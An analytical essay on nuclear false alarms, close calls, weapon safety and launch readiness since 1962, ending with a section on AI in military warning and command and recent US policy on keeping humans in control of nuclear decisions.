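*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London research institute Chatham House, argued that luck had helped prevent nuclear use. It described 13 incidents from 1962 to 2002 and concluded that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", had several times prevented disaster. One example involved Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States and had a code to warn his handlers of an imminent Soviet attack.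 They received the coded warning, which was false, after his arrest in October 1962. According to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), the British officer Gervase Cowell used his own judgement and did not act on it.

Eric Schlosser made a similar argument about weapons accidents in his book *Command and Control*. In his review for The American Scholar, Sagan thought Schlosser had understated the danger of the mistaken flight from Minot in 2007, because the pilots did not know they were carrying nuclear weapons and would not have followed the nuclear emergency procedures if something had gone wrong in the air.

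In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the close calls since 1945 and argued that none came near nuclear war. He credited prudent leaders and working safeguards.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lewis and colleagues define risk as probability combined with consequence, so even a small chance of nuclear war counts as a high risk for them. Their main finding is that the probability is above zero and higher than most people had thought. Tertrais could accept that and still deny that any single incident came close to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues also cover more than the risk from a nation's own systems, since they attribute four of their 13 cases to the escalation of a conflict alone.

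"Disobedience" also describes their most famous case poorly. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He thought war might have begun and, another officer later recalled, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for instructions.

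Lewis and colleagues themselves report that a launch from B-59 needed the agreement of three senior officers. Standing orders allowed a launch only if depth charges had ruptured the hull, if the submarine was under fire on the surface, or if Moscow gave the order. The charges damaged B-59's radio antennas, but they mention no ruptured hull. Arkhipov was therefore probably upholding the rules, and the requirement for a third officer worked as intended. Luck still mattered, because the other three submarines required only two officers to agree. On one of them, Captain Nikolai Shumkov readied torpedoes mainly because he feared that the political officer, whose agreement was supposed to be a safeguard, would report him for hesitating.

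### What divides the accounts of 1980, 1983 and 1995

In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence consultant Peter Huessy used Hart and Goldwater's findings to answer William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense who had cited the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 as a reason to scrap American land-based missiles. Huessy replied that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, that two kinds of sensor had to confirm an attack, and that American forces "can always wait". The first two points are strong for June 1980. For the decades since, Huessy's evidence is that nobody he has spoken to knows of such a conference. His third point is too confident, because launch under attack had entered the war plan eight months before the chip failed.

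How close the June 1980 false alarm seems to have come to disaster depends heavily on whether the disputed telephone calls to Brzezinski took place. If they did, and he was a minute from calling the President, the error had almost reached the one person who could order a launch. Otherwise, it got no further than duty officers and generals. Lewis and colleagues accept the calls. They give the totals as 220 and then 2,200 missiles, which the faulty chip could have produced more easily than the 250 in Gates's memoir. But they put the first call at 2:26 a.m., when the first false display at SAC showed only two missiles, so at least the time must be wrong.

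There is better evidence that the response to the earlier alarm, in November 1979, was less orderly than Brown told Carter. Senator Charles Percy was at NORAD's headquarters at the time, and Lewis and colleagues quote his recollection that "panic broke out" for six minutes that seemed like hours.

Accounts differ on whether the September 1983 alarm had to pass through Petrov to reach the Soviet leadership. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, wrote that Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concluded from memoirs and interviews that the computers had probably sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. Other alarms had reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

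Officers there could have called the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff into a conference. Podvig argues that the most these men could then have done was issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the Soviet launch system could not physically carry out a launch order until this command connected it. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch. Podvig therefore considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely", and Lewis and colleagues concede that someone above Petrov might have reached the same conclusion he did.

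Podvig's account is the more detailed of the two, but it describes what officers were supposed to do, and Sagan's cases are a reason not to assume they would have done it. Podvig admits that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, and that the system could technically have launched on warning alone. A preliminary command would also have removed a physical barrier to launch at a very tense time.

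The third incident took place on 25 January 1995, when scientists in northern Norway launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII. A Russian early-warning radar detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for sending a preliminary command, to talk to his military leaders.

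If Yeltsin was telling the truth, a false alarm reached a head of state, which did not happen in the American incidents of 1979 and 1980. Podvig doubts him because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Some of Podvig's evidence comes from an oral history workshop written up by Benoît Pelopidas, who is on the more alarmed side of the debate and co-wrote the Chatham House study.

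### Attempts at a number

Some analysts have tried to calculate the risk. In 1986 Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott modelled a false alarm during a crisis. Such a model combines the rate of alarms, the length of the crisis, and the time officers have to dismiss an alarm before a launch decision is due.

The conference counts for 1979 and early 1980 can illustrate the first step, which is estimating the chance of a serious alarm during a crisis. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. If a crisis does not change that rate, the chance of at least one conference is 9 per cent in a 13-day crisis and 20 per cent in a 30-day crisis. Estimating the chance of war also requires the probability that leaders would launch in response to such an alarm, which they have never done.

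Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, instead started from crises in his *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that might have led to a crisis like that of 1962, one of which did. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war:

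3/50 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 a year

That is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The upper figure is 25 times the lower, and the whole difference comes from the two guesses. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) quotes Kennedy's own estimate of the chance of war during the crisis as "between one in three and even", which is near the top of Hellman's range or above it. Hellman's result includes wars that leaders might have chosen to start as a crisis grew worse, so it does not measure only the risk from a nation's own systems. It also leaves out false alarms in quieter times.

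Hellman (2020) later tried to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. He thought 10 per cent was almost surely too high, because at that rate the chance of 70 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 1,600.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) contains the most detailed of these models. In a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler defined inadvertent nuclear war as one that begins when a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires back. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. They assumed that false alarms and crises occur at random around an average rate, and estimated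 how likely American and Russian leaders would be to launch after an alarm.

In a much simplified version with invented figures, crises take up 5 per cent of the time. In calm periods, serious false alarms arrive at a rate of two a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch. In a crisis, they arrive at a rate of six a year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance. The yearly risk of a launch is then about 0.32 per cent, or roughly 1 in 300. Each row of the table changes only one of the invented figures.

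| Figure that changes | Range tried | Yearly risk of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in crisis | 2 to 10 per cent | 0.14 to 0.62 per cent |
| Yearly rate of serious false alarms in a crisis | 3 to 12 | 0.17 to 0.62 per cent |
| Chance of a launch per alarm in calm periods | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.30 to 0.49 per cent |
| Chance of a launch per alarm in a crisis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.05 to 3.0 per cent |

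The last figure matters most, and nobody has data for it. Historians can count crises and alarms, but even those records are thin. Barrett and colleagues' American conference counts cover 1977 to 1983, according to their *Appendix and Supplement*, and little has become public since.

Such a model is more useful for comparing policies, because some errors in the inputs affect both sides of the comparison. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three worked, the modelled risk fell if both countries lowered their alert levels part of the time or made it easier to tell a real submarine attack from a false alarm. The institute warned that either step might change the risk of intentional nuclear war, which the model did not include.

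Later work has not narrowed the range much. In *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) mapped more of the ways a nuclear war could start but did not estimate the total probability, because they thought one paper could not support an estimate. Tegmark reported guesses ranging from 0.01 to 1 per cent a year. Podvig (2025) assessed particular incidents in words rather than numbers.

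### What a clean record can show

The missing probability, that an alarm leads to a launch, has to be estimated from judgement or from the fact that no launch has happened. If each alarm has the same chance *p* of causing a launch, the chance of no launch in *n* alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often find the value of *p* that makes this chance 1 in 20. The record rules out any higher value at 95 per cent confidence.

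| Record without a launch | Highest chance compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 4 threat assessment conferences | 53 per cent per conference |
| 147 conferences on possible threats | 2 per cent per conference |
| 3,703 routine conferences | 0.08 per cent per conference |
| 45 years of the Cold War | 6 per cent per year |

The 53 per cent is an upper limit on the chance that a threat assessment conference ends in a launch, not an estimate of that chance. It is high because it rests on only four cases. An argument that the true figure is far lower must rely on other evidence, such as the procedures or the behaviour of the officers.

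The first three rows all describe the same 18 months, and each ceiling would allow two or three launches in that time. The figures in the second and third rows are lower because those rows include more minor events, which makes each event look safer but doesn't reduce the risk over the year.

A different method gives a single estimate instead of a ceiling, but it needs a starting assumption. Someone who first treated every yearly probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after 45 peaceful years, put the chance for the next year at 1 in 47, or about 2 per cent. Starting with more faith in the safeguards would give a lower figure.

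### Crises and survivors

These calculations assume that every alarm carries the same risk and that alarms do not affect one another, but neither is true in a crisis. Forces on alert produce more strange signals, and officers who expect an attack are slower to dismiss them. Crews may also have bypassed a safeguard to be ready sooner, as they did at Malmstrom in 1962. Petrov doubted the warning on his screen partly because he did not expect an attack to come without warning. That reason would have been much weaker during a war in Europe.

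An analyst who averages over calm and crisis will therefore underestimate the risk. With the invented figures above, the average rate is 2.2 serious alarms a year and the average chance of a launch is 0.06 per cent. Multiplying them gives 0.13 per cent a year, less than half the correct 0.32 per cent, because alarms are more frequent in a crisis, when each is also more likely to lead to a launch. Crises account for about 94 per cent of the total risk in that example. None of the four threat assessment conferences took place during a superpower crisis like that of 1962, so they provide almost no evidence about the risk in one.

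Decades without nuclear war are only modest evidence that the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. That evidence is weaker still because people can only study a past they survived.

If a nuclear war left only one historian in ten alive, then across many possible histories at the higher of those two risks, about 95 per cent of the historians living after 45 years would look back on a record with no nuclear war. At the lower risk, more than 99 per cent would. A historian who reasons only from being alive would therefore expect a clean record almost as strongly at the higher risk as at the lower. If a war killed every historian, any historian left to study the question would see a clean record, however great the danger had been.

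Near-misses are less vulnerable to this problem, since people survive them and can compare how often they happened. However, Bennett considers the known close calls a biased and incomplete set that can still help set a lower limit on the risk. Podvig describes a close call that is not on the Chatham House list. In January 1978, while showing his equipment to a senior party official, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Command posts up to the General Staff received a warning of missiles from China. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

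### What officers prove by catching an error

A false warning that officers catch is evidence of how often the equipment fails and how well people correct it, but it can be much stronger evidence of the first. NORAD's equipment produced two convincing false warnings of attack in the 18 months to June 1980. That is about 100 times more likely if such errors occur once a year than if they occur once in 20 years. Officers caught both, which is only 1.2 times more likely if they catch 99.9 per cent of such errors than if they catch 90 per cent. It would take about 22 catches in a row to favour the higher catch rate by ten to one.

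The two alarms were therefore strong evidence of danger to anyone who had believed that such errors almost never happened. Someone who already expected one every year learned only that officers had caught them, which was weak evidence of resilience. Hart and Goldwater and their critics could reasonably change their minds in opposite directions in response to the same night in June 1980.

The number of barriers left also matters. In November 1979 officers took several minutes to establish from satellite and radar data that there was no attack, but nobody had yet called the President, who would still have had to order any launch. At Goldsboro in 1961 only one switch kept the bomb from exploding. A near-miss stopped early is better evidence of resilience, provided the later barriers would have worked for different reasons.

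Podvig describes one Soviet incident where we can count both successes and failures. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure, which supports Lewis and colleagues' point about disobedience. But if each centre has a 1 in 30 chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one of 30 will obey is 64 per cent. The mistake was harmless because the order was only for an alert.

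Podvig thinks Soviet officers dismissed false alarms partly because they knew how unreliable their equipment was. That protection weakens as equipment improves and people begin to trust it. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its written doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects the Russian command still prefers to wait for an explosion.

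## 1990 to today: the argument that one's own arsenal was the neglected danger

Some people who ran or served in American nuclear forces came to believe that those forces had been more dangerous than the attack they were meant to deter. One of them, William Perry, Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1997, wrote in *Deep Dive with William J. Perry, 19th US Secretary of Defense* (Perry, 2022) that American strategy assumes a planned Russian attack, while "our real danger is from an accident, such as responding to a false alarm", or from a political miscalculation. In 2007, Perry, two former secretaries of state and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had already called for longer warning times.

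General Lee Butler took command of Strategic Air Command in January 1991 and then ran its successor, Strategic Command, until 1994. In a 1998 speech, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation as *National Press Club*, he said that the risks of nuclear war had "never been properly weighed by those who brandished it". Physics Today's *Nuclear weapons dangers and policy options* reports that he feared accidental war, above all from a false alarm of a missile attack. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in *Mad Fiction* (2014) that "unleashing the forces took priority over preventing their use by accident".

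### Two risks that readiness moves in opposite directions

Perry explained that the United States keeps missiles that can leave their silos within minutes of an order because it expects a surprise attack. Blair (2018) thought the launch procedure could pressure a President into ordering "retaliation" for a false alarm. A precaution against deliberate attack therefore adds to the risk from a country's own systems. Butler and Blair add that officials accounted more fully for the danger of attack than for this risk, and all three conclude that the government accepted more readiness than was safe.

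That conclusion also requires the neglected risk to have been fairly large. Officials who undercounted a tiny risk would still have made the right choice. A simple model shows how large it has to be:

total risk = risk of deliberate attack + own-system risk

More readiness should lower the risk of attack and raise the risk from the country's own systems. It makes the country safer only while the first risk falls by more than the second rises. In this invented example, officials correctly judge how readiness affects the enemy and misjudge only how it affects their own forces.

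| | Low readiness | High readiness, as officials expect | High readiness, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of deliberate attack per year | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Own-system risk per year | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| Total per year | 0.6% | 0.45% | 0.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe in 45 years | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Officials think they have cut the total risk by a quarter, but they have raised it by a sixth. They probably would not learn this from experience, because 45 quiet years are likely at either level of risk.

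The answer depends on the figures used, and in this example readiness does more good than harm as long as own-system risk stays below 0.3 per cent. The model also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, although one bomb exploding by accident would kill far fewer people than a war. Readiness may deter less than officials hope, because, as Butler pointed out, a force strong enough to guarantee retaliation can look to a suspicious enemy like one designed to strike first.

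### Locks set to zero

Nobody has real figures to put into the model, but historians can check whether officials neglected the danger from their own weapons. One test is how the military treated permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara about the locks on the Minuteman missiles. McNamara said that in the 1960s he had personally made sure the missiles had locks, which he regarded as essential. Blair told him that SAC had installed the locks but set them to all zeros, and that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." As a launch officer in the 1970s, Blair had used a checklist that required crews to check that the locks were set only to zeros.

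According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Pentagon denied the story, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Enabling a missile readies it to accept a launch command.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. According to a Minuteman manual in force in 1973, the eight code switches would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist told the crew to turn an enabling switch but had no step for entering a code, which the checklist of March 1978 included. SAC's official history for 1977 records that new panels would remove the enabling code from the control centre, and that crews would have to receive it with the launch order.

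The documents support Blair on the main point. Before 1977, a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. McNamara was just as mistaken if, as the Air Force might argue, zeros that nobody had to enter were not really a "code", because in that case the crews had no code at all.

Launching a Minuteman still took two people to turn keys, and a second crew normally had to agree. But according to Blair, a single crew's "vote" would fire its whole squadron of 50 missiles after a delay of at least 30 minutes, unless another crew vetoed it. Huessy says Blair used to claim he could have launched missiles alone, then took this back by writing in 2019 that only the President could order a launch. Huessy confuses legal authority with physical ability, which is all the lock affected.

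Bombs had a similar gap. Blair says that their locks were active in storage, but that crews set the locks to zero when they loaded the bombs onto alert bombers. From then on, protection relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay.

SAC's motive for using the zeros is less certain. Blair believed it worried more about locks delaying a wartime launch than about someone launching without authority, but none of the documents he quotes gives a reason. The evidence for why SAC abandoned the zeros is better. According to Blair, it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and to make up for the extra duty it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so SAC needed a technical barrier. Blair had been lobbying for working locks since 1974 because he feared that terrorists might seize a control centre, and SAC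 acted when the locks also helped it save money.

### Repairs that engineers already knew how to make

Accident safety is better documented than the locks are. Three physicists led by Sidney Drell reviewed it for Congress. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), reproduces the numerical limits that the Defense Department set in 1968. During normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty parts would cause a nuclear explosion had to be no more than 1 in a billion over a weapon's life. In a crash or fire, the chance of a nuclear explosion had to be no more than 1 in a million per accident.

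By 1972, Sandia's engineers had found a way to meet the second limit. They put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that kept out stray electricity. Power could enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closed only after a coded signal from the crew, and the other only after it sensed the motion of a real flight. The weapon also contained a weak link, a part it needed to detonate. In a fire, this part would fail before the strong links did, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

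Tests suggested that a single strong link would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, so two independent ones should meet the limit of 1 in a million. At Goldsboro in 1961, several safety devices had operated together because they all responded to a fall from an aircraft. There was better reason to treat the new strong links as independent, because a crash might reproduce the conditions of a flight but was very unlikely to also produce the crew's code.

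New bombs began to receive this system in 1977, but older ones still lacked it. A presidential task group under William Clark reported in 1985 that the government had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, and called it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons". In 1990 only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had the new system. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which summarises the Drell panel's findings, reports that most of the stockpile still needed modifying or retiring to meet all the modern criteria.

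The panel was most concerned about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile aboard SAC's alert bombers. A bomber might catch fire while its crew practised starting the engines, or another aircraft might crash into it beside the runway. Either accident could scatter plutonium, or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. People had warned about the missile repeatedly since 1974, but SAC kept it on alert until 1990 and removed it after the problem became public. In June 1980, false warnings had led SAC crews to start their engines, so an error in the warning system could have led to a weapons accident.

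Sagan wrote in The American Scholar that Stan Spray, Bob Peurifoy and their colleagues at Sandia had to overcome the Air Force's fear of losing readiness. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the delay also happened because the programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget and gave priority to building new ones, and because officials expected to replace the old weapons soon. It made sense not to spend money on bombs they expected to scrap, but SAC could have taken those bombs off alert bombers instead of keeping them there for 16 years after the first warnings.

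The delay is good evidence of neglect because the remedy had little military downside. The panel called the electrical system "relatively simple and inexpensive", and it would be hard to argue that better switches in American bombs would have made Soviet leaders more tempted to attack.

Insensitive high explosive, another improvement, is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire, but it weighs more for the same energy, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful. In 1983 the designers of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, chose conventional high explosive instead. They also placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, said in 1990 that the W88 was safe and met all current standards, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The panel argued that people now understood the uncertainties better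 than in 1983, and that the end of the Cold War might justify a different choice.

The Titan II missile that exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 is a more ambiguous case. SAC's headquarters had kept the silo closed for fear that an explosion would throw the warhead out, but the explosion threw it out anyway. The warhead's last arming mechanisms had not operated and its high explosive did not go off, so in that sense its safety features worked. Blair cites a model in which a full nuclear explosion would have killed or injured a few thousand people nearby. He adds that fallout could have killed hundreds of thousands more, depending on the weather.

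SAC had a reason to keep this old liquid-fuelled missile, which Blair calls the best American weapon for destroying Soviet leaders' bunkers. The accident shows the risk of keeping it. To show that officials neglected that risk, one would need to know what they had been told about leaks and how they weighed that information.

The Drell panel also found that officials had underestimated some risks because they did not know enough. Computers could not simulate an accidental detonation in three dimensions until the late 1980s. The simulations showed that an unintended nuclear explosion was more likely for some warheads than anyone had believed, so officials had misjudged the danger from their own weapons even where they took it seriously. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government resolved most of the panel's concerns during the 1990s, largely by retiring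 old weapons.

### Why officials might have undercounted it

Critics often blame secrecy for this neglect. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Butler recalled that he first saw the whole war plan in January 1991, although his earlier work in Washington had included setting policy for it. He also first read the full history of accidents then, and it "chilled" him. Blair says that before the 1980s senior civilians could not inspect the book of options that an aide carried for the President. Engineers often lacked the accident reports they needed to make weapons safer.

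Secrecy explains McNamara's mistake about the locks, but not the delay in repairing the weapons, because the people responsible for them knew about the problem. The House Armed Services Committee's panel pointed instead to who made the decisions. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members reported to that service. An officer who delayed a weapon might damage his career. At the Energy Department, which shared responsibility for safety, the senior nuclear weapons post went without a permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990.

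The panel proposed independent teams of experts to look for dangers that designers had missed. It also wanted to require proof from anyone who claimed a weapon was safe, because officials had been satisfied with a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

Butler thought the enemy mattered as well. He and his colleagues had believed that the Soviet Union was "poised to strike without warning and without mercy". An enemy with missiles and hostile leaders is easier to picture than a worn-out chip or a foam cushion beside a heater. Each accident also has a different cause, so a series of them may not look like one continuing danger.

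Defence planners also tend to assume the worst about an enemy but judge their own forces by how they normally perform. Suppose the evidence is consistent with readiness lowering the annual risk of attack by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points and raising the annual risk from a country's own systems by 0.05 to 0.55 points.

| Figures the planner uses | Attack risk removed | Own-system risk added | Effect on the total |
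|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of both ranges | 0.20 | 0.30 | Rises by 0.10 |
| Worst case for the enemy, middle for own forces | 0.35 | 0.30 | Appears to fall by 0.05 |
| Worst case for both | 0.35 | 0.55 | Rises by 0.20 |

The planner in the second row uses no false information, but he reaches the opposite answer because he assumes the worst about one danger and estimates the other realistically. Assuming the worst may be prudent, but only if he does it for both dangers.

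Measurement may add to the imbalance. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how Strategic Command reports every year on the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. The military can test this with simulated launches, but it can't test how often a President would launch because of a false warning. An organisation that rewards measured performance will tend to improve its ability to fire, even if nobody in it is careless about accidents.

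A decision from the 1990s suggests that fear of attack often outweighed other concerns. According to Blair, investigators found that hackers might be able to take over a radio transmitter that sent launch orders to submarines. Because its submarines could wait, the Navy was able to change its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an order that arrived without warning. The Air Force did not make the same change for its Minuteman crews, because a delay during a surprise attack might mean losing the missiles.

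### The reply from deterrence

Defenders of high readiness can accept much of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because nuclear deterrence may have prevented a far greater danger. Butler himself granted that nuclear weapons had "summoned great caution in superpower relationships". Suppose high readiness cut the risk of deliberate attack from 2 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent. If it also raised the risk from a country's own command and control systems by 0.3 percentage points, the total risk would still have fallen by 1.4 points, even if officials had never thought about the risk from their own systems.

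Nobody can observe the attacks that deterrence prevented, so critics cannot rule out that it prevented some. But they can fairly question whether deterrence required keeping weapons on high alert. Soviet leaders might have been just as cautious without loaded bombers beside the runway, because American submarines would survive any strike. The deterrence argument therefore supports having nuclear weapons more strongly than it supports keeping them ready to fire within minutes.

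Defenders of high readiness might answer that submarines deter only if someone can still order them to fire. Blair's own research supports them on this point. Secret studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and cut their communications with the forces. An enemy who believed this might have risked a sudden strike, and lower readiness would have made that risk more tempting.

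But launching on warning was a poor solution to this problem, because submarine missiles might have destroyed Washington before a President could give the order. Blair thought that doubts about retaliation made both sides more inclined to strike first in a crisis. If so, readiness gave less protection than its supporters claimed, and the survivable command system that Odom had wanted was the better solution.

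Defenders also point to the safety record. The Drell panel was critical, but it praised the "extreme care and high professionalism" of the services and noted that no accident had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968. It also called the quick repair of some unsafe nuclear artillery shells exemplary. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called the nuclear part of the record "perfect" because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

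This is good evidence that American officials did not ignore safety, but much weaker evidence that the weapons met their own standard. If 32 serious accidents happen without a nuclear explosion, the usual statistical test rules out only a risk above about 9 per cent per accident. Showing a risk of 1 in a million in the same way would take about three million accidents. Engineers had to rely on tests and calculations instead, and in the late 1980s the calculations for some warheads turned out to be too optimistic.

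### Missiles in silos, up to 2026

The argument now centres on land-based missiles. In December 1996, *Statement By Gens. Goodpaster and Butler* urged the government to lower the alert status of nuclear weapons and reduce their numbers. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert "may create unacceptable risks of accidental or ...", according to the National Security Archive. Neither he nor Barack Obama ended the practice, and Obama's 2013 guidance kept the option of launching on warning. In 2026 the United States still has about 400 Minuteman missiles on alert and is developing a replacement, Sentinel.

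Perry wants to retire the silo missiles. In an article quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, he wrote that they "could even trigger an accidental nuclear war". His case is stronger for these missiles than for the rest of the arsenal because they may be destroyed while the President waits for proof of an attack, whereas a submarine commander loses nothing by waiting. If submarines already provide most of the deterrence, retiring the silo missiles would remove much of the risk posed by the country's own systems and sacrifice little protection.

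Supporters of the silos think they protect the country by being targets. An enemy who wanted to disarm the United States would have to attack hundreds of them. Without them, the enemy could try to destroy the bombers and the submarines in port, and gamble that the surviving American leaders would not retaliate with the submarines at sea. A critic in HuffPost calls this argument implausible because an attacker would still face certain retaliation. Supporters also doubt that submarines will always be able to hide.

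Officials reject the idea that the missiles are on a hair trigger. The Federation of American Scientists reported that General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, did so at a congressional hearing in March 2017. Huessy cites a White House official, Bob Bell, who said in 1999 that the United States had never had a launch-on-warning strategy. The war plans have included the option to launch on warning since 1979, but Bell's statement is compatible with them if he meant that the United States did not depend on launching early.

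The ability to launch within minutes has little military use unless a President might launch before an attack lands, and if he might, a false warning could lead to a launch. Defenders of this ability can reply that Russia does not know whether he would wait, and that its uncertainty deters an attack. The benefit then depends on preserving some real chance of an early launch, which carries the risk of a mistaken one.

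In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) proposed that governments rule out nuclear use until they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their own soil. The United States could adopt this policy and still keep its silo missiles, which would leave an enemy hundreds of targets to destroy. Kimball also warned that if the New START treaty lapsed, the American and Russian arsenals would have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. The treaty expired in February 2026, which makes it easier for planners on both sides to assume the worst about each other.

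A policy of waiting would be easier to trust if a physical change made a fast launch impossible. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, but the wartime targets stayed in the missiles' memories. According to Blair, the agreement added no time to the launch procedure, and crews could reselect the old targets as easily as changing a television channel.

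## 2018 to 2026: AI inside military warning, intelligence and command

A physical delay before launch would also protect against errors by software, which may now include AI. Geist and Lohn consulted experts for the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Some hoped that better information would make leaders calmer in a crisis, while others feared that leaders would act on a machine's bad advice. Most public evidence since then comes from the use of AI in non-nuclear military intelligence, because governments keep their nuclear systems secret.

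### Where AI could enter the chain

A program with no authority to launch missiles can still influence the decision by shaping what a President or a general sees beforehand. This danger is less obvious than that of a program that can launch missiles by itself. The Cold War errors in this table happened without AI, and in each case only people could have ordered a launch.

| Stage | What AI might do | A Cold War error at that stage |
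|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Judge whether a patch of heat is a rocket | Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 |
| Combined picture | Merge data from many sources into one display | Test data on the command posts' screens, November 1979 |
| Intelligence | Summarise reports and judge an enemy's plans | KGB reports of war preparations that their own writers doubted |
| Advice | List and rank a commander's options | A checklist that sent crews to their bombers on any indication, June 1980 |
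| Messages | Format and send reports or orders | A chip that turned line checks into attack reports, June 1980 |

Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, claims to already use AI to alert government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. The company also used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. One correct forecast cannot show whether such forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time; that would require counting the false warnings too.

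### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to check each other's compliance, and the agreement does not cover the information used to make that decision. The following month Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a President's order.

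The executive branch had gone further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to *informing* the President's decision as well as executing it. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024 came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* describes. The prohibited uses included removing that human.

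On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11. NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The ban has therefore lapsed unless newer guidance restores it. The policy that Congress set did not lapse, because a President cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 an outdated burden on American adoption of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* linked the change to a wider effort to roll back Biden-era oversight and stay ahead of China.

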